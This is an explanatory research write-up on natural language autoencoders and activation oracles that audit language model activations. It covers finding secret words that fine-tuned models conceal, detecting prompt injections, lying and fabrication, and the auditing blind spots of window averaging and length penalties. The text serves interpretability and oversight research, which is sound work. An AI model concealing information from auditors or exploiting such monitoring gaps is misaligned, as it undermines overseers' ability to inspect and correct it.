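In Bazzani and Mossing's Qwen3-8B NLA, the verbalizer receives activations from 28 layers, 8 to 35, all from the same token. Each activation fills its own slot in the prompt. The reconstructor still rebuilds only the layer 24 activation. The researchers also tried having it rebuild layers 8, 12, 16 and 20, but saw no clear benefit.

The multilayer NLA revealed the secret word more often than the standard NLA on the six models whose word was easier to find in an early layer than in the layer the standard NLA reads. It also more often mentioned concepts that the researchers had inserted at layer 12, which is unsurprising because its input includes that layer. On the other tests, it did about as well as the standard NLA or better.

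A multilayer NLA's explanations are harder to interpret because a reader can't tell how early the model inferred an idea. If an explanation mentions a spider, the idea might come from layer 10 or from layer 35, where the activation is close to a prediction of the next token. Bazzani and Mossing also suggest that the verbalizer may leave out useful information from other layers if it doesn't help to rebuild layer 24.

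Activation oracles benefit from extra layers too. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, moving from layer 18 to layer 22 raised a benchmark score by 0.025, and reading five layers, 21 to 25, raised it by 0.05. The largest gain was on tasks that compare two versions of a model. But the longer input can slow training, and according to the paper, a single layer at about 65% depth achieves most of the improvement.

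Applying an existing verbalizer to layers it never trained on takes less compute. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* describes a small reproduction trained on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. Its builder ran it on all 28 layers with 2,000 texts. From layer 10 to layer 25, the FVE was positive, and the explanations led to clearly better reconstructions than explanations of other texts did. They had no such advantage at the first two layers or the last one. The builder concludes that a few verbalizers spread across the network could cover most of it.

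These scores show only that the explanations identify the text at those depths. Bazzani and Mossing's results with secret words are better evidence that a verbalizer can report ideas from a layer it wasn't trained on.

### Adding the earlier tokens

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer a summary of everything before the current token. Let *h*(*t*) be the layer-24 activation at the current position *t*, and *h*(*s*) the activation at an earlier position *s*. The summary *z* is a weighted sum over all earlier positions:

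*z* = sum of *a*(*s*) · *V h*(*s*)

The weights depend on how well each earlier activation matches the current one:

*a*(*s*) = exp(τ · cos(*h*(*t*), *K h*(*s*))) / total

Here *K* and *V* are learned matrices, and "total" is the sum of the same exponential over all earlier positions, so the weights add up to 1. *K* determines which earlier activations count as a match, and *V* determines what information from them goes into the summary. The learned number τ controls how much more weight the best matches get. With τ = 0, every position has the same weight. With τ = 5, a position with a cosine of 0.8 has about 20 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.2, because exp(5 × 0.6) ≈ 20.

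The summary fills a 29th slot in the verbalizer's prompt. This attention pooling made the NLA better at revealing when a book was written and left the other results roughly unchanged, as reading 12 neighbouring activations did.

The researchers then combined the 28 layers, the pooling and a short final training phase that rewarded accurate claims. The resulting NLA did better than the standard one on most tests, but not at estimating a blog author's age or detecting whether a misleading hint had caused an error.

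Pooling activations from more of the passage also weakens the argument that a verbalizer can infer little on its own because it receives only one activation. With pooling, it may recover more of the text and infer more from it. This could explain the gain on dating books, since Claude Opus 4.8 dates the same excerpts well from the text alone.

### Averaging over a window

To cover long transcripts with fewer explanations, Bazzani and Mossing average the activations in a window of *w* tokens and explain the average:

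average = (1/*w*) × sum of *h* / ‖*h*‖ over the last *w* tokens

Dividing each activation by its length prevents a few very long ones from dominating. With non-overlapping windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 explanations instead of 10,000, and windows of 256 tokens reduce that to 40.

Averaging can make information harder or easier to find, depending on how many tokens share it. Suppose a concept contributes 0.2 to the activation at one token in a window of 16. It contributes 0.2/16 = 0.0125 to the average, but would contribute the full 0.2 if it were present at all 16 tokens. Components that vary at random from token to token partly cancel, shrinking to about a quarter of their size, since 1/√16 = 1/4. Relative to this background, the concept becomes four times weaker if it is present at one token and four times stronger if it is present at all 16.

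Bazzani and Mossing observed both effects. In the secret-word models, the word appeared in explanations far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, so widening the window made the NLA steadily worse at finding it. When Qwen3-8B made up a missing fact, explanations at any token of the invented value were about equally likely to indicate that it was fake. Widening the window therefore revealed more fabrications, until it extended past the invented value into unrelated text.

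The multilayer NLA had never received activations averaged over several tokens during training, so the researchers trained a multiscale version. In its training, 75% of the examples use a single position, and the rest use a window of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens with equal probability. The verbalizer receives the averages at all 28 layers, and the reconstructor rebuilds the average at layer 24.

The multiscale NLA was better than the multilayer NLA at revealing secret words and inserted concepts when it read wide windows. When it read single positions, the two did about equally well on most tests, but the multiscale NLA found secret words more often. The researchers can't explain that difference.

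An auditor usually doesn't know in advance how many tokens the relevant information covers, so no single window width is safe. They could start with wide windows and then examine suspicious ones token by token, but that would miss a short signal that disappears in the first pass. The training passages were at most 300 tokens long, and none of the tests was an audit of a long transcript.

### Choosing which tokens to explain

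Torrielli and colleagues still explained one activation at a time, but looked for the tokens most worth explaining. They used the released NLAs to explain every token of the transcripts in four datasets, which produced 4.7 million explanations. A judge marked whether each explanation concerned the threat being audited, such as an instruction that an attacker had inserted into a document. The researchers then tested ways to pick promising tokens without first generating explanations.

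A simple ranker based on the layout of the chat uses a token's position and the part of the chat it belongs to, such as the user's message or the template text between messages. In 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, it ranked tokens better than any single measure of the model's computation, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token.

The table shows the success rate from explaining only 5% of the tokens, as a share of the success rate from explaining every token. Success means getting at least one relevant explanation for a transcript, or at least three in the last column.

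| Dataset | Layout ranker | Random choice | Layout ranker, three relevant explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 99.5% | 76.1% | 78.5% |
| Models with secret words | 95.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On a fourth dataset, Liars' Bench, the ranker reached only 81.3%, because the evidence of lying is spread over the whole conversation. Tensor Trust is a weak test of the ranker, because most explanations in that dataset were relevant regardless of where they came from.

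The last column matters because auditors treat repetition as a sign that a claim is true. An auditor can find one relevant explanation in a few tokens but needs more to find several that support one another. The judge assessed only whether an explanation was about the threat, not whether it was correct.

The savings may be smaller in a real audit. The researchers trained the ranker on labelled explanations from the same dataset, where the threat tends to occur in the same part of the conversation. An auditor looking for an unknown problem has no such labels. The median transcript had between 74 and 264 tokens, depending on the dataset, so these results don't show how well the method works on long transcripts, where it would be most useful.

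### Writing shorter explanations

Reading also becomes cheaper if the verbalizer writes less. An independent researcher trained several NLAs on Qwen3-8B with a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount from the reward for each token:

reward = reconstruction reward − λ × number of tokens

With λ = 0.001, the explanations were 28% shorter than without a penalty, and the FVE was almost unchanged (0.007 higher). With λ = 0.002, they were about 40% shorter, and the FVE fell by 0.015. The explanations were still getting shorter when training stopped after 250 steps. The researcher had mistakenly not trained the reconstructor during reinforcement learning, but got similar results after correcting this and repeating two of the runs.

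Much of an ordinary explanation therefore seems unnecessary for reconstruction. The shorter explanations use terser wording and also leave things out, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes to the reduction in length. Without a length penalty, training does little to discourage useless text, and the KL penalty favours the longer style of the warm start.

With a stronger length penalty (λ = 0.03), the verbalizer usually wrote only a few words from the end of the source text or just the final token, and sometimes nothing. These words are very useful to the reconstructor but give an auditor no new information. Explanations could lose a less prominent idea, such as a suspicion of being tested, long before they lose the quoted words. A builder who adds a length penalty would therefore need to check both the FVE and what the explanations omit.

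One proposed refinement is to have the verbalizer mark several stopping points in each explanation and to score the reconstruction at each one. This would encourage it to put the most important information first, so that an auditor could read only as far as necessary.

### Reusing an NLA after fine-tuning

A developer may produce many versions of a model during training, and building an NLA for each would be very expensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their Claude NLAs from a version that has had only supervised fine-tuning or a little reinforcement learning. They report that these NLAs also seem to work on the pretrained model and other versions derived from it, but they did not study this carefully.

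Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured such transfer in October 2026. For each of the four open models with a released NLA, they used 20 versions fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They compared the original NLA's FVE on these versions with its FVE on the original model. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations:

shift = ‖*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)‖² / spread

Both activations come from the same token of the same prompt, after rescaling. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as the original model's activations typically lie from their average on neutral prompts. The table gives the median shift and the average change in FVE:

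| Target model | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | 0.088 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | 0.097 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | 0.101 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | 0.177 | −0.075 |

The NLAs for Qwen and Gemma worked about as well or better on the fine-tuned versions. The gains may have occurred because fine-tuning made the activations more alike, which can raise the FVE when the spread is fixed. Llama's NLA did much worse on prompts about the secret, but its FVE started so high that it remained comparable to the original Qwen model's.

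An NLA can stop working on a model after heavier training. The Qwen NLA failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B but was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Blasi Núñez and colleagues recommend measuring the shift as a quick check before reusing an NLA. But the shift isn't a reliable predictor by itself, since Gemma-3-27B had a large shift and lost little FVE.

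### Describing what fine-tuning changed

An auditor with both versions of a model can subtract one activation from the other and have the verbalizer explain the difference:

Δ = *h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)

Both models process the same prompt, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's should cancel much of what they encode about the prompt and leave mainly the effect of fine-tuning. But the verbalizer was trained on whole activations, so it may not be able to describe the difference between two.

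Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this kind of arithmetic on word analogies within one model. For example, they computed *h*(king) − *h*(man) + *h*(woman) and checked whether the explanation included "queen". Over about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of explanations included the right word when the activations came from the words themselves. The explanations almost never included the subtracted word. The result also held for most analogies where the activation of "king" alone would not have produced "queen". However, the verbalizer could produce "queen" from "king" and "woman" alone, so it would be useful to know how often it does so without the subtraction.

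They then explained differences between the secret-word models and their originals, using neutral prompts that never mentioned the word, and recovered the word for most of the models. It appeared most reliably at tokens before the user's message, in the system prompt and the chat template, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks. An auditor can therefore find the word without designing a special prompt or having the model write anything.

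The words "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" appeared in explanations for all the models, including those with other secrets. Auditors would therefore need to check whether a finding also appears in explanations for other fine-tuned versions before trusting it.

Torrielli and colleagues made a similar comparison with ordinary activations instead of differences. Three fine-tuned versions of a model, each with its own secret word, processed identical text. The explanations included the version's own word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text could not have produced these differences, so this is strong evidence that explanations can contain information from the activations that is absent from the text.

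Extra training on differences can help. After training on six secret-word models and a set of analogies, the Qwen verbalizer named the secret word in 35.8% of explanations for seven new models, up from 9.2%. Gemma-3-12B improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen verbalizer also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something, so rewarding one kind of finding may make a verbalizer report another kind less often.

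A broader change is harder to identify than a single word. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. An agent used each method's output to describe what the training had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | 3.55 |
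| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to each model, without activations | 1.80 |

The Activation Difference Lens combines several older tools and needs no training. The NLA's explanations usually began with a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing, perhaps partly because the warm start teaches the verbalizer to describe text this way. The agent mistook the recurring genre labels for the main finding.

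### Describing what a stack of layers does

The same subtraction can compare two depths of one model. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural language transcoder, which explains how the activation changes between layer *N* and a later layer *M*:

Δ = *h*(*M*) − *h*(*N*)

The verbalizer describes this change, Δ, and the reconstructor rebuilds it from the description. For the first experiment, Hao used all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, so Δ was the final activation minus the initial embedding. In the warm start, the model that wrote the sample descriptions received the source text and lists of tokens the layers had made more or less likely, while the verbalizer received only Δ.

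Reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.119 to 0.503. The rebuilt changes led to the same most likely next token as the original in 29.5% of cases, up from 11.9%. Hao then checked 100 explanations for two things, whether the predicted continuation was plausible and whether the claims about promoted and suppressed tokens were correct:

| | Token claims correct | Token claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
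| Continuation plausible | 20 | 28 |
| Continuation implausible | 28 | 24 |

Each kind of claim was right in 48 of the 100 explanations. If the two were unrelated, about 23 explanations would get both right (0.48 × 0.48 ≈ 0.23). Only 20 did, so explanations with a plausible continuation were no more likely to describe the change correctly. Hao found that the verbalizer sometimes labeled a token as promoted because it was likely at the end, even though the layers had made it less likely.

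Using the whole network also makes this a weak test of the idea. If the final activation has a much larger norm than the embedding, subtracting the embedding changes little, and the transcoder does nearly the same job as an NLA for the last layer. A stack with fewer layers would be more informative. Even then, Δ is only the net change, so different computations inside the stack could produce the same Δ. Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

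### Answering questions about activations

NLA training can also prepare a model to become an activation oracle. But training the model to reproduce the preceding tokens is simpler and often worked as well, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLA training is not currently the most practical way to build a strong oracle.

The oracles also made confident errors. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about a memorable brand name. The team finds such errors harder to recognise than those of an ordinary verbalizer, because the oracle can build a plausible story around the question. The team trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, and suggests that more varied questions, or mixing questions into the NLA's reinforcement learning, might work better.

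NLAs and these oracles are hard to move to an unrelated model because both start as copies of their target. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a small adapter that converts one model's activations into inputs for another. When Qwen3-4B answered questions about activations from Llama-3.1-8B, its answers scored 0.274 for word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.286 when Llama answered questions about its own activations. A smaller model can thus explain a larger one with less compute. But the adapter first learns to recover the input text, and the answers also draw on the explaining model's knowledge, so an auditor would still need to check whether a conclusion came from the target or from the explaining model.
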